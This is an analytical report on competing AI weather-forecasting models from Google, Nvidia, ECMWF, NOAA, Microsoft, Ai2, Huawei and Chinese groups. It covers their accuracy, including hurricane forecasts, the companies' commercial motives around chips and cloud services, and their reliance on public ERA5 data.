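Nvidia and Google handle the delay in getting a forecast's starting conditions differently. Nvidia's HealDA is meant to replace a weather centre's analysis, with some loss of accuracy. Google's WeatherNext 3 keeps the ECMWF analysis and adds newer data. Google's method produces better forecasts today, but it can't run without ECMWF.

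### Hurricane forecasts

Google's strongest evidence comes from tropical cyclones, partly because the US National Hurricane Center has used Google's model during two seasons. Forecasters usually rely on two kinds of model for these storms. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, so global models are good at predicting its path. Its strength depends on heat and moisture close to its centre, so forecasters have used detailed regional models to simulate these conditions.

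Google trained a single network, WeatherNext Cyclones, on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It predicts a storm's position, maximum wind speed and size directly, along with the global weather. Alet and colleagues reported the results in Nature in August 2026. On storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of path, strength and size were on average at least a day ahead of those from leading operational models, according to the abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. Its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as older models' two-day forecasts, with a typical error of around 100 kilometres in position and 11 knots (20 kilometres an hour) in wind speed.

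The accuracy of the strength forecasts was a surprise, because the model works on a 28-kilometre grid and a hurricane's most violent winds can occupy a narrower ring than that. Google DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why the forecasts are so good and hopes outside researchers will help find out, which is a practical reason to publish the weights.

Part of the improvement in strength forecasts may come from how Google measured it. Google compared the average of an ensemble with single forecasts from some of the regional models. Averaging cancels out random errors, and Alet and colleagues acknowledge that this gives ensembles an advantage on the score they used. The comparison of storm paths with ECMWF's ensemble doesn't have this problem. Scientists from the Hurricane Center and the UK Met Office helped write the paper, so it draws on forecasters' expertise but isn't an independent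 test.

Live forecasts are more convincing, because nobody can adjust a model to storms that haven't happened yet. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa strengthened rapidly before it struck Jamaica, and Google says its model helped the Hurricane Center predict both events early enough for people to prepare. This is Google's own account of one storm, but its researchers also cite the center's verification report for the 2025 season as evidence that the model set a new standard.

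In 2026 Google kept working with the center and increased the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000. The larger ensemble is meant to include unlikely but dangerous outcomes, such as a storm that strengthens as quickly as Melissa did.

Users of the open models can get most of this skill. Google published the cyclone model that ran during the 2025 season, and in tests on storms from 2024, WeatherNext 3 predicted paths and strength only slightly more accurately than WeatherNext 2. The newer model's ensembles were also more overconfident about strength and size. Google's researchers think this may be because a larger network fits its limited storm data too closely.

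### Is Atlas or WeatherNext more accurate?

The companies' main papers don't compare Atlas with WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext 3. Nvidia's researchers compared Atlas with GenCast. Google compared WeatherNext 3 with WeatherNext 2 and with ECMWF's models, including AIFS, the centre's AI model. In a six-week live test in summer 2026, WeatherNext 3's scores for conditions above the surface were about 10% better than those of the AIFS ensemble in the first week of the forecast.

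Comparing Google's and Nvidia's models through their results against GenCast is unreliable. Google says WeatherNext 2 improved on GenCast by around 10 to 20%, while the most accurate version of Atlas beat GenCast for about a week and then had no clear lead, which seems to favour Google. But the same reasoning fails for two of Nvidia's own models. It implies that Atlas should beat FourCastNet 3, which only nearly matched GenCast, yet FourCastNet 3 did slightly better than Atlas when both started from identical conditions.

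Brightband, an American forecasting start-up, runs a live ranking of weather models called Operational WeatherBench, which could provide a fairer comparison. Google cites the ranking as independent evidence that WeatherNext 3 is the most accurate global model so far, but its announcement didn't include any scores or name the models that WeatherNext 3 had beaten (PPC Land, 2026). Readers can't tell from the announcement whether Atlas was among them, or whether the lead was large enough to matter.

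Brightband also produces daily forecasts with Atlas and belongs to Nvidia's programme for start-ups, so it has no obvious reason to favour Google. This makes the ranking more credible. Brightband could also compare the two companies' models on the same days.

Other researchers could make the comparison. Anyone can download Atlas and WeatherNext 2, start both from the same ECMWF analysis and check the forecasts against weather stations. WeatherNext 3's weights aren't public, but its past forecasts for 2026 are, and Google is adding those for 2024 and 2025.

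WeatherNext 2 would have an advantage in such a test because Google trained it on data up to the end of 2024 and then adapted it to ECMWF's live analyses. Nvidia trained Atlas only on ERA5 data up to 2019. Weather services have to start their forecasts from live data, so one choosing between the two models would want to know the result, even though some people might consider the test unfair to Atlas.

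### How Google benefits from weather models

WeatherNext 3 supplies the weather in Google Search, the Gemini app and Google Maps, where people can look it up for free. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and a reliable forecast gives people another reason to use its products. PPC Land, which covers the marketing industry, noted that a forecast with five-kilometre resolution, updated every hour, could let advertisers change an advertisement by neighbourhood and by hour, for example to promote umbrellas just before a shower.

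Google also supplies forecasts to other companies. Developers can put the forecasts in their own apps through the Google Maps Platform, although Google didn't publish a price for the new version when it launched WeatherNext 3. Analysts can use them in BigQuery, Google's database service, and Earth Engine, its service for maps and satellite data. Researchers who want all 64 members can get them from Google Cloud Storage.

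People can get Google's forecasts without a paid contract by filling in a form, which Google usually approves within five to seven working days. But a retailer that combines the forecasts with its sales records in BigQuery has a reason to keep those records on Google Cloud and pay to analyse them there. Google is then doing much the same as Nvidia, giving away forecasts to sell cloud services as Nvidia gives away models to sell chips.

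Live forecasts fall under a separate agreement for experimental data, with stricter terms than those for the open models. Google advises users not to rely on WeatherNext 3 as their only source where lives or property are at risk. An hour after the time a forecast describes, its data move to the CC BY 4.0 licence. Under Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025), the wait was 48 hours. The shorter wait helps researchers, but forecasters need data about the future, which always fall under the stricter agreement.

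This arrangement takes very little computing, because Google can run a forecast once and give it to everyone. If each 15-day forecast from WeatherNext 3 took ten minutes on a TPU, ten times as long as one from the cyclone model, four daily ensembles of 64 members and 20 shorter ones would need about 71 TPU-hours a day, or about three TPUs running all the time. The ten minutes is an assumption, but even if the true figure were several times higher, Google would need few chips to supply forecasts to billions of people.

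Unlike Google, Nvidia gains most when each customer runs its own forecasts. A company that is happy with Google's forecasts doesn't need to run a weather model.

It is less obvious why Google published WeatherNext 2 if its business depends on supplying forecasts. Google says it wants to help researchers, weather agencies and non-profits build better and more local forecasts. It also had less to lose by publishing the model, since a better one was almost ready. Openness may also help Google win the trust of public agencies. NOAA, which includes the Hurricane Center, was already using Google DeepMind's technology when it chose Google Cloud for its main forecasting computers. There is no public evidence that this earlier use led to the cloud contract, but the contract is probably worth far more to Google than licensing a weather model would have been.

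### Do Google's models create demand for Nvidia chips?

People can get forecasts from Google's models in three ways, and Nvidia's chances of a sale are different in each:

| What the customer does | Model | Who runs it | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights | WeatherNext 2 | The customer | The customer's choice, including Nvidia GPUs |
| Orders a custom forecast on Google Cloud | WeatherNext 2 | Google Cloud, for that customer | Nvidia A100 or H100 GPUs |
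| Uses Google's forecast data | WeatherNext 3 | Google, for everyone | Probably TPUs |

The clearest case is the custom service, in which customers pay Google to run its weather model on Nvidia's chips. They choose the number of members, the length of the forecast and, if needed, the starting conditions. Google makes TPUs and used them for its own hurricane forecasts, but its *Working with the model on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* tells customers to request Nvidia A100 or H100 GPUs and doesn't explain why.

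Google's service uses one GPU for each ensemble member, so a 64-member ensemble takes 64 GPUs. If each were in use for ten minutes, including startup, the run would take about 11 GPU-hours and cost about $31 at the November 2026 rental price of $2.95 an hour for an H100. One such run a day would cost about $11,500 a year. Customers can also reserve GPUs to avoid waiting when demand is high, as it might be during a major storm. Keeping 64 H100s reserved all year at the same price would cost about $1.7 million. Guaranteeing speed could therefore create far more demand for chips than running the forecasts, although the service can also release idle GPUs automatically.

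Organisations that download the weights can choose their own hardware. WeatherNext 2-mini, which has a coarse 111-kilometre grid, takes 20 to 25 seconds to produce a 15-day forecast on an older TPU. Google lets people try it on one for free, so a student can use the model without buying a chip. According to Hugging Face's *weathernext2 mini*, an outside programmer's version also runs on an ordinary processor or a small GPU such as the P100, which Nvidia introduced in 2016.

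Running a large ensemble with the full model requires a faster chip. Google wrote the original in JAX, its own framework for AI programs, which works with both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The outside programmer has converted the full model to PyTorch, the framework that Atlas uses. This makes the model easier to use for people who already work with PyTorch, most of whom probably have Nvidia GPUs. It could also make the model easier to run on AMD's chips.

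Nvidia gains as much when a weather service buys its first Nvidia GPU to run WeatherNext 2 as when it buys one to run Atlas, and Google paid to develop WeatherNext 2. This fits the theory of complements, and it also weakens the commercial case for Earth-2, since Nvidia gains less from developing its own global model if Google keeps publishing good ones that run on Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia can't count on that, because Google has already withheld WeatherNext 3 and could adapt future open models to run best on TPUs.

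The datasets that Google opened in November may do more for chip sales than its models do, because training takes far more computing than forecasting. Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) introduced the two datasets, which Google had used to develop WeatherNext 3. SatWeave combines images from five geostationary satellites into one global picture every hour, in 17 channels of visible light and infrared. PARDIG estimates rainfall worldwide every 15 minutes on a ten-kilometre grid. Google made it by training an AI model to predict the readings of a satellite that carries a rain radar but sees only a small part of the earth at a time. In Google's own checks, PARDIG matched ground radar and rain gauges more closely than NASA's IMERG did.

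PARDIG and SatWeave could both be useful to people who work with Nvidia's models. The European version of StormScope, Nvidia's storm model, predicts satellite images but not radar, so a researcher could use PARDIG to train a network that estimates rainfall from the predicted images. SatWeave could be used to train a global storm model. Either project might use Nvidia GPUs, although Google keeps the data on its own cloud, which also rents out TPUs.

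Google's free forecasts, by contrast, can reduce Nvidia's sales. A solar company that needs tomorrow's cloud cover can get a new WeatherNext 3 forecast every hour without buying a GPU or hiring anyone to run a model. Nvidia's best prospects are customers for whom the ready-made data aren't enough. An insurer that studies one-in-a-thousand floods needs many more than 64 ensemble members, and a government may not want its storm warnings to depend on a service that Google calls experimental.

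## Where do the other developers of AI weather models stand?

Weather agencies, Microsoft, a non-profit institute and several Chinese groups also publish AI weather models. Many of these run on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can profit from other developers' work. But the models also gave forecasters good free alternatives before Earth-2 was complete. Huawei is the developer most like Nvidia, because it makes both AI chips and a weather model and sells them together.

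| Developer | Latest models | What outsiders can get | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS v2 (May 2026) | Weights, software, training data, live forecasts | Better forecasts for its member states |
| NOAA | AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS (December 2025) | Live forecasts | Faster and cheaper public forecasts |
| Microsoft | Aurora 1.5 | Weights and code | Customers for its weather and cloud services |
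| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | HiRO-ACEv2 (October 2026), Vernier (December 2026) | Weights and code | Progress on its non-profit mission |
| Huawei | Pangu-Weather | Weights of the original version | Sales of chips and cloud systems |
| Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science | FuXi 2.0 (2024), FuXiWeather2 (2026) | Weights of earlier versions | Uses in shipping and energy |
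| Shanghai AI Laboratory | FengWu V2 | Weights of V1 | Commercial uses, through the company Techwind |

### The weather agencies' own models

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, joined the centre's regular forecasting service in February 2025. One version makes a single forecast and another makes an ensemble. ECMWF upgraded both on 12 May 2026 and added its first AI forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the new model's wave-height errors were about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model.

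ECMWF publishes more of its work than any other developer in the table. Anyone can download the AIFS weights, or get the forecasts for free as soon as they are ready. ECMWF and European national weather services also developed Anemoi, the open-source software behind AIFS, which a forecaster could use instead of Nvidia's PhysicsNeMo to train a model. In its review of 2025, ECMWF says it added a copy of ERA5 already prepared for training that year.

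The centre does this work largely on Nvidia hardware. To meet growing demand for machine learning, it added new equipment in 2025, including 120 Nvidia GH200 chips that more than doubled its GPU capacity. Its cloud service offers member states another 32 Nvidia A100s. According to VAST Data, a storage company, ECMWF trained AIFS in about three days on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer that also uses Nvidia GPUs.

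Routine AI forecasts need very few GPUs, so most of the 120 chips must be for training and research. ECMWF is a clearer example than any Earth-2 user of AI forecasting leading a weather centre to install Nvidia chips. But ECMWF runs its own model for its regular forecasts.

ECMWF does not sell chips, and its member states pay for most of its work. When it made a portable version of its physics-based model open source, ECMWF (2026) said this would allow more people to contribute and would strengthen its position as a trusted partner. National weather services that build on Anemoi can likewise improve the software that ECMWF uses.

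NOAA began running three AI systems in December 2025. AIGFS makes a single global forecast, AIGEFS makes an ensemble, and HGEFS combines that ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reported that in early tests AIGEFS stayed accurate 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics-based ensemble, and that HGEFS did better than either. NOAA therefore still has a reason to pay for physics-based forecasts.

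The AI part takes little computing to run. A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based equivalent, TechSpot reported, so 50 of them would take about 15% of the computing of one conventional forecast. The figure leaves out training, but NOAA also reduced the computing needed for that. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agency made AIGFS by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. When NOAA moves its forecasting to Google Cloud, it will be able to rent either Nvidia GPUs or Google's TPUs.

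### Microsoft and the Allen Institute

Microsoft designed Aurora so that users could adapt one network to several tasks, including forecasts of air pollution and ocean waves. The current version, Aurora 1.5, adds 22 variables, hourly forecasts and ensembles. In tests described in Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5*, the ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based one on 88.9% of the combinations of variable and forecast length. In the announcement, Microsoft doesn't compare the model with Nvidia's Atlas or Google's WeatherNext 2, or name the chips it used for training.

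Microsoft calls the new version open source and has published its code and weights. It also offers Aurora through Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and sells support and finished forecasts to companies that don't want to run the model themselves. The energy company BKW uses Aurora 1.5 alongside Microsoft's other weather models. Microsoft's weather team supplies forecasts to Windows, Bing and other products on more than a billion devices, so the company would need good models even if it had no outside customers.

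Microsoft therefore gains from Aurora much as Google gains from WeatherNext. It competes with Nvidia in weather models, but its cloud business is also one of the largest buyers of Nvidia GPUs. If many companies ran large Aurora ensembles on Microsoft's cloud, some of their money would reach Nvidia.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) sells neither chips nor cloud computing, and says it aims to share the benefits of AI widely, not to make a profit. Its HiRO-ACEv2 climate model produces simulations in three-kilometre detail for about a 300th of the cost of the physics-based model it imitates, according to Ai2's *HiRO-ACEv2*. The weights have a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Ai2 warns on the download page that the model is unsuitable for weather forecasting because the institute trained it only on simulations.

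Ai2's newer model, Vernier, competes more directly with CorrDiff, Nvidia's downscaling model. Vernier takes NOAA's three-kilometre forecast for the next two days and adds detail down to 100 metres, covering the continental United States and nearby parts of Canada and Mexico. In tests at weather stations and in months left out of its training, it reduced wind errors by 59%, temperature errors by 26% and errors in dew point, a measure of humidity, by 38%. Ai2's *Introducing Vernier* also reports that it beat Google's WeatherNext 3 on wind and temperature but not on dew point.

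Ai2 trained Vernier on data from tens of thousands of weather stations, whereas forecasters usually train CorrDiff on detailed physical simulations. G42 needed roughly 1.75 million core-hours of simulation to produce its 200-metre training data for Abu Dhabi. Ai2's method avoids those simulations but needs enough stations to learn from, so it would be harder to use in many of the countries that lack good local forecasts.

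### Huawei sells the model and the chips

Huawei makes Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's GPUs in China. Its researchers introduced Pangu-Weather in 2022 and released the weights, which anyone can run on an Nvidia GPU. The original model did not help Huawei promote Ascend, since the developers trained it on Nvidia V100s, according to their 2023 paper in Nature.

Huawei has since tied its weather model more closely to its own hardware. AAP's *Shaping the Future beyond Chatbots* reported that in July 2023 Huawei launched Pangu 3.0, a family of AI models whose uses include weather forecasting, and introduced Ascend cloud services at the same event. By July 2026 it was supplying the weather model and the chips as parts of one system.

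The customer was Yalong Hydro, a Chinese power company that operates dams, wind farms and solar plants along the Yalong River. It needs weather forecasts to predict how much water will reach its reservoirs and how much wind and solar power it can sell. Huawei supplied Pangu-Weather together with its servers, cloud software, storage, network and Atlas AI accelerators (Huawei, 2026). (Atlas is Huawei's name for its Ascend-based systems, which are unrelated to Nvidia's weather model of the same name.) Huawei now plans to promote its cloud software and Pangu-Weather together to other large energy companies in China.

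Huawei thus openly uses a weather model to help sell AI hardware, as critics suspect Nvidia of doing. Forecasting probably uses only a small part of the hardware, because the same system also runs language models and schedules power production. Huawei's announcement gives no price or number of chips, but it suggests that a weather model can be worth more as part of a large sale than its small computing needs imply.

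Yalong Hydro bought a finished system whose parts all came from Huawei or ran on its hardware. Nvidia, by contrast, lets anyone download Atlas and supply their own computer, so it relies on users' habits and the quality of its software to get them to choose its GPUs.

Huawei also has a counterpart to Nvidia's Earth2Studio, called MindSpore Earth. It is a collection of weather and climate models that work with MindSpore, Huawei's framework for writing neural networks and an alternative to PyTorch. MindSpore's list of these models marks each one that runs on neural processing units (NPUs), the type of chip Huawei makes. The global models on the list include Google's GraphCast, the Chinese model FuXi and Nvidia's FourCastNet, but not Pangu-Weather. Nvidia's free model therefore gives Huawei's customers another reason to use Huawei's chips.

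*Deploying Atmospheric and Oceanic AI Models on Chinese Hardware and Framework* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a move involves. The team, from Tsinghua University and Huawei, worked with FourCastNet, GraphCast and an ocean model called AI-GOMS. PyTorch lets a program change its calculations while it runs, but MindSpore requires the whole sequence to be set in advance, so the researchers had to redesign the code. MindSpore also lacked some of the Fourier operations that AI-GOMS uses to break a map into waves, so they used equivalents where they could and wrote the rest themselves.

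The most detailed results are for the ocean model. With 16 chips, one pass through the training data took 90 minutes on Nvidia A100s and 93 minutes on Huawei's Ascend 910b. After conversion to MindSpore, the model took 90 minutes on the Ascend chips too. Chips from Sugon, another Chinese company, were slower. In a test with smaller batches of data, they took 210 minutes, compared with 147 for the A100s.

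These results show that a company with enough reason to move an open weather model to its own chips can do so without losing much speed. Huawei employees took part in the work, and the A100 dates from 2020, so the tests don't establish that Huawei's chips match Nvidia's best. The tests used the 2022 version of FourCastNet, which is much simpler than Atlas.

### China's other models and its weather agency

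FuXi's developers aim it at industries that would benefit from more detailed forecasts. FuXi 2.0 forecasts up to 15 days ahead in hourly steps, on a grid of about 11 kilometres. Xinmin Weekly (2024) reported that the team had adapted it for wind and solar farms and for choosing ships' routes, a service that Chinese shipping companies had long relied on foreign suppliers to provide.

Techwind runs the commercial side of FengWu and develops its industrial uses. Its technology chief said in AsiaOne's *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (2026) that FengWu had predicted Typhoon Dolphin's landfall five days ahead to within 30 minutes and 30 kilometres. He also said AI models were still worse than conventional ones at predicting a storm's strength.

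FengWu V2, the newest version, is less open than V1. FengWu's developers released V1's weights but haven't published details of how they retrained it to make V2, according to *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026). In that comparison, V2 generally did worse than V1, except in predicting the energy available to thunderstorms. The researchers expected V2 to do worse because they scored both versions against ERA5, and V2 was designed for live forecasting.

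The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) strongly influences which of these models succeed. In 2025 it was testing more than a dozen of them. The Star's *Huawei’s AI weather model among top performers in China tests* (2025) reported that provincial weather bureaus would adopt the best models first and the developers of those models would get priority access to official weather data. FuXi's chief scientist told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that his team had the best overall result. The agency began a second round in April 2026, according to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026).

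Nvidia may find it hard to sell chips to China's weather services, however good its models are. In September 2026 Sugon and a CMA research centre announced that a Chinese physics-based model had produced a 10-day global forecast at five-kilometre resolution in under an hour. Xinhua's *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026) emphasised that both the model and the supercomputer were Chinese.

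China is also offering AI forecasting to other countries. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026) describes tools that receive satellite data and make forecasts locally in countries with little computing power. These countries are among the natural customers for Nvidia's "sovereign" forecasting. If they adopt the Chinese tools, they will have less need for Earth-2 and perhaps for the GPUs to run it.

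### Why Earth2Studio runs other developers' models

Nvidia's toolkit runs models from almost every developer in this section. Nvidia's *earth2studio.models.px* lists Pangu-Weather, FuXi, FengWu and GraphCast, and Nvidia also supports AIFS, Aurora and Ai2's ACE2. According to a copy of the toolkit's description on Ecosyste.ms, Nvidia added WeatherNext 2 within months of Google releasing the weights.

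Each developer arranges data in its own way. Earth2Studio puts a small program, called a wrapper, around each model so that they all accept and return data in the same form. A forecaster can then replace one model with another and keep most of the code that fetches the starting data and stores the results. Stefan Weissenberger of Nvidia presented this common interface as a feature of the toolkit in slides at an ECMWF workshop (Weissenberger, 2025).

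Scientists find this useful even if they have no interest in Nvidia's own models. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) used Earth2Studio to run Pangu-Weather and FengWu. When Nvidia announced Earth-2, Brightband's chief executive, Julian Green, welcomed open models for a similar reason, saying that they make comparison and improvement easier.

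Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support other developers' models. It can gain whichever model customers choose, as long as they run it on Nvidia's chips, whereas a company that sells forecasts needs them to choose its own model. Suppose 100 weather services each plan to spend $60,000 on hardware, and 20 of them prefer Atlas. A toolkit that ran only Atlas would be useful to those 20, who plan to spend $1.2 million in total, while one that runs all the leading models is useful to all 100, who plan to spend $6 million. The wrappers cost Nvidia little because the other developers have already paid to train the models.

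Wrapping other developers' models protects Nvidia if it is wrong about which model will be best. It doesn't help when the best model isn't available to download, as with WeatherNext 3, or when a customer buys a complete system from Huawei. A wrapper also doesn't give Nvidia exclusive rights to a model. AMD has published its own instructions for Aurora and GenCast, and Huawei has converted GraphCast and FuXi.

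Supporting so many models also makes Nvidia's own less necessary for selling chips. If a forecaster buys an Nvidia GPU to run AIFS, it would be hard to credit Atlas with the sale.

### Good free models came before Earth-2

Critics of the commercial case for Earth-2 can point out that forecasters already had a choice of free models. ECMWF (2026) dates the first competitive AI systems to February 2022, Pangu-Weather to November and GraphCast to December of that year. By the time Nvidia released Atlas in January 2026, ECMWF had been using AIFS for its regular forecasts for almost a year and had published the weights. Someone who chose Atlas then could probably have bought the same GPU to run AIFS instead.

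Atlas had a modest lead in accuracy over GenCast, but that is unlikely to have brought many new organisations into forecasting. The alternatives have since improved, with the releases of AIFS v2, WeatherNext 2 and Aurora 1.5. For global forecasts, Nvidia's open models may mostly have moved users from one free model to another.

However, one of the first two systems on ECMWF's timeline was Nvidia's own FourCastNet. From 2023, ECMWF ran FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and later Aurora every day alongside its physics-based model. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) wrote that these models had inspired AIFS, and that their open release had helped weather forecasters to trust AI. ECMWF later installed 120 Nvidia chips. Nvidia may therefore have gained more from the free models of 2022 and 2023 than it will from those of 2026.

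Even so, FourCastNet was only one of several influences on ECMWF. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather would probably have persuaded the centre without it, in which case Nvidia would still have sold the chips. The case shows that free models can lead a weather centre to buy GPUs, but not that the chipmaker has to supply the models.

ECMWF stopped running all four outside models in May 2026. Ben Bouallègue and his co-authors explained that the models were increasingly out of date. Pangu-Weather and the version of Aurora that ECMWF used didn't predict rain, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to ensemble models. The German, Canadian and American weather agencies had also begun to supply forecasts from their own AI models.

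The argument that Nvidia came too late is weaker for the other parts of Earth-2. Few free models turn raw observations into a starting point for a global forecast, as HealDA does, or predict storms across a whole country from satellite images, as StormScope does. HealDA and StormScope are therefore more likely than Atlas to bring Nvidia users it wouldn't otherwise have had. Nvidia's lead in local detail looks less secure now that Ai2 has released Vernier.

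### How all of them depend on public data

Nearly all the global models in this section were trained on ERA5. The published versions of Pangu-Weather and FengWu used data from 1979 to 2017, and ECMWF trained the AIFS ensemble on data from 1979 to 2022. The FuXi team thanked ECMWF in *FuXiWeather2* (2026) for ERA5 and other data. Even Vernier, which was trained on weather station data, needs a new NOAA forecast every time it runs.

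Live forecasts also need new observations, and ECMWF uses about 60 million for each starting point. Governments pay for most of the satellites and many of the other instruments. A company can train a model for a few hundred thousand dollars only because taxpayers have already paid for decades of observations and the computing that turned them into ERA5.

This dependence continues after training. ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in May 2026. Ben Bouallègue and his co-authors tested the outside models on two months of starting conditions from the new system. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, trained only on ERA5, did about as well as before. GraphCast, Aurora and the old AIFS did worse because their developers had fine-tuned them on analyses from earlier versions of ECMWF's system. That extra training usually improves a model's live forecasts but makes it more sensitive to changes in the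 data.

Clare and colleagues found that the old AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground were up to 20% larger with data from the upgraded system. They largely solved the problem in AIFS v2 by training it on trial data from that system. ECMWF had an advantage because it knew what it was about to change and could produce the trial data itself. Other developers who fine-tune on its analyses have to adapt their models to each upgrade or accept worse forecasts.

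### Should companies build on public data?

ECMWF gives its data to everyone, including companies that compete with it. Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Nvidia all built their models on its ERA5 data. Ben Bouallègue and his co-authors write that all four made a significant contribution, and stress that the companies released their models openly, which they see as giving something back to the public.

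NOAA got even more in return, because it was able to adapt a model that Google had already trained on ERA5 into a public forecasting system, without paying for the first and most expensive stage of training. The UK Met Office is exploring a similar use of Aurora. Doug McNeall, who leads its work on data-driven climate modelling, said in Microsoft's announcement that Aurora lets the office's scientists apply their own data and expertise to climate problems.

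This defence applies only to what companies publish. Google also trained WeatherNext 3 with public data, but keeps its weights private. FengWu's developers have given little information about V2. Nvidia compares well with both, since it has published the weights of its main models and most of the information needed to retrain them.

Open weights also make a weather agency less dependent on its supplier. If Google stopped publishing models, NOAA could keep running and retraining AIGFS, but it would have to find its next design elsewhere or develop one itself. ECMWF's experience shows how soon an agency can need a new model. Within about three years, developers had replaced some of the four outside models it used, and others lacked forecasts that users needed. ECMWF could stop using them without much difficulty because it had built AIFS.

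Chinese developers worry about relying on foreign suppliers for both data and chips. The FuXi team said in 2024 that it planned to build a Chinese equivalent of ERA5 so that its models would no longer depend on foreign training data, but two years later it was still using ERA5. Sun and colleagues gave reliance on foreign hardware as a reason for moving weather models to Chinese chips. The CMA has taken a more controlling approach than ECMWF. It wants "orderly and standardized development" and can reward the developers it prefers with priority access to its data.

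Agencies elsewhere have written less about depending on Nvidia's chips than on companies' models, perhaps because chips are easier to replace. But a weather service that downloads Atlas for free may still have to pay Nvidia for the hardware. Taxpayers would then have paid for the observations, ERA5 and the GPUs, while Nvidia paid to develop the model. How good a bargain that is for the public depends mainly on whether the service could run the model just as well on another company's chips.
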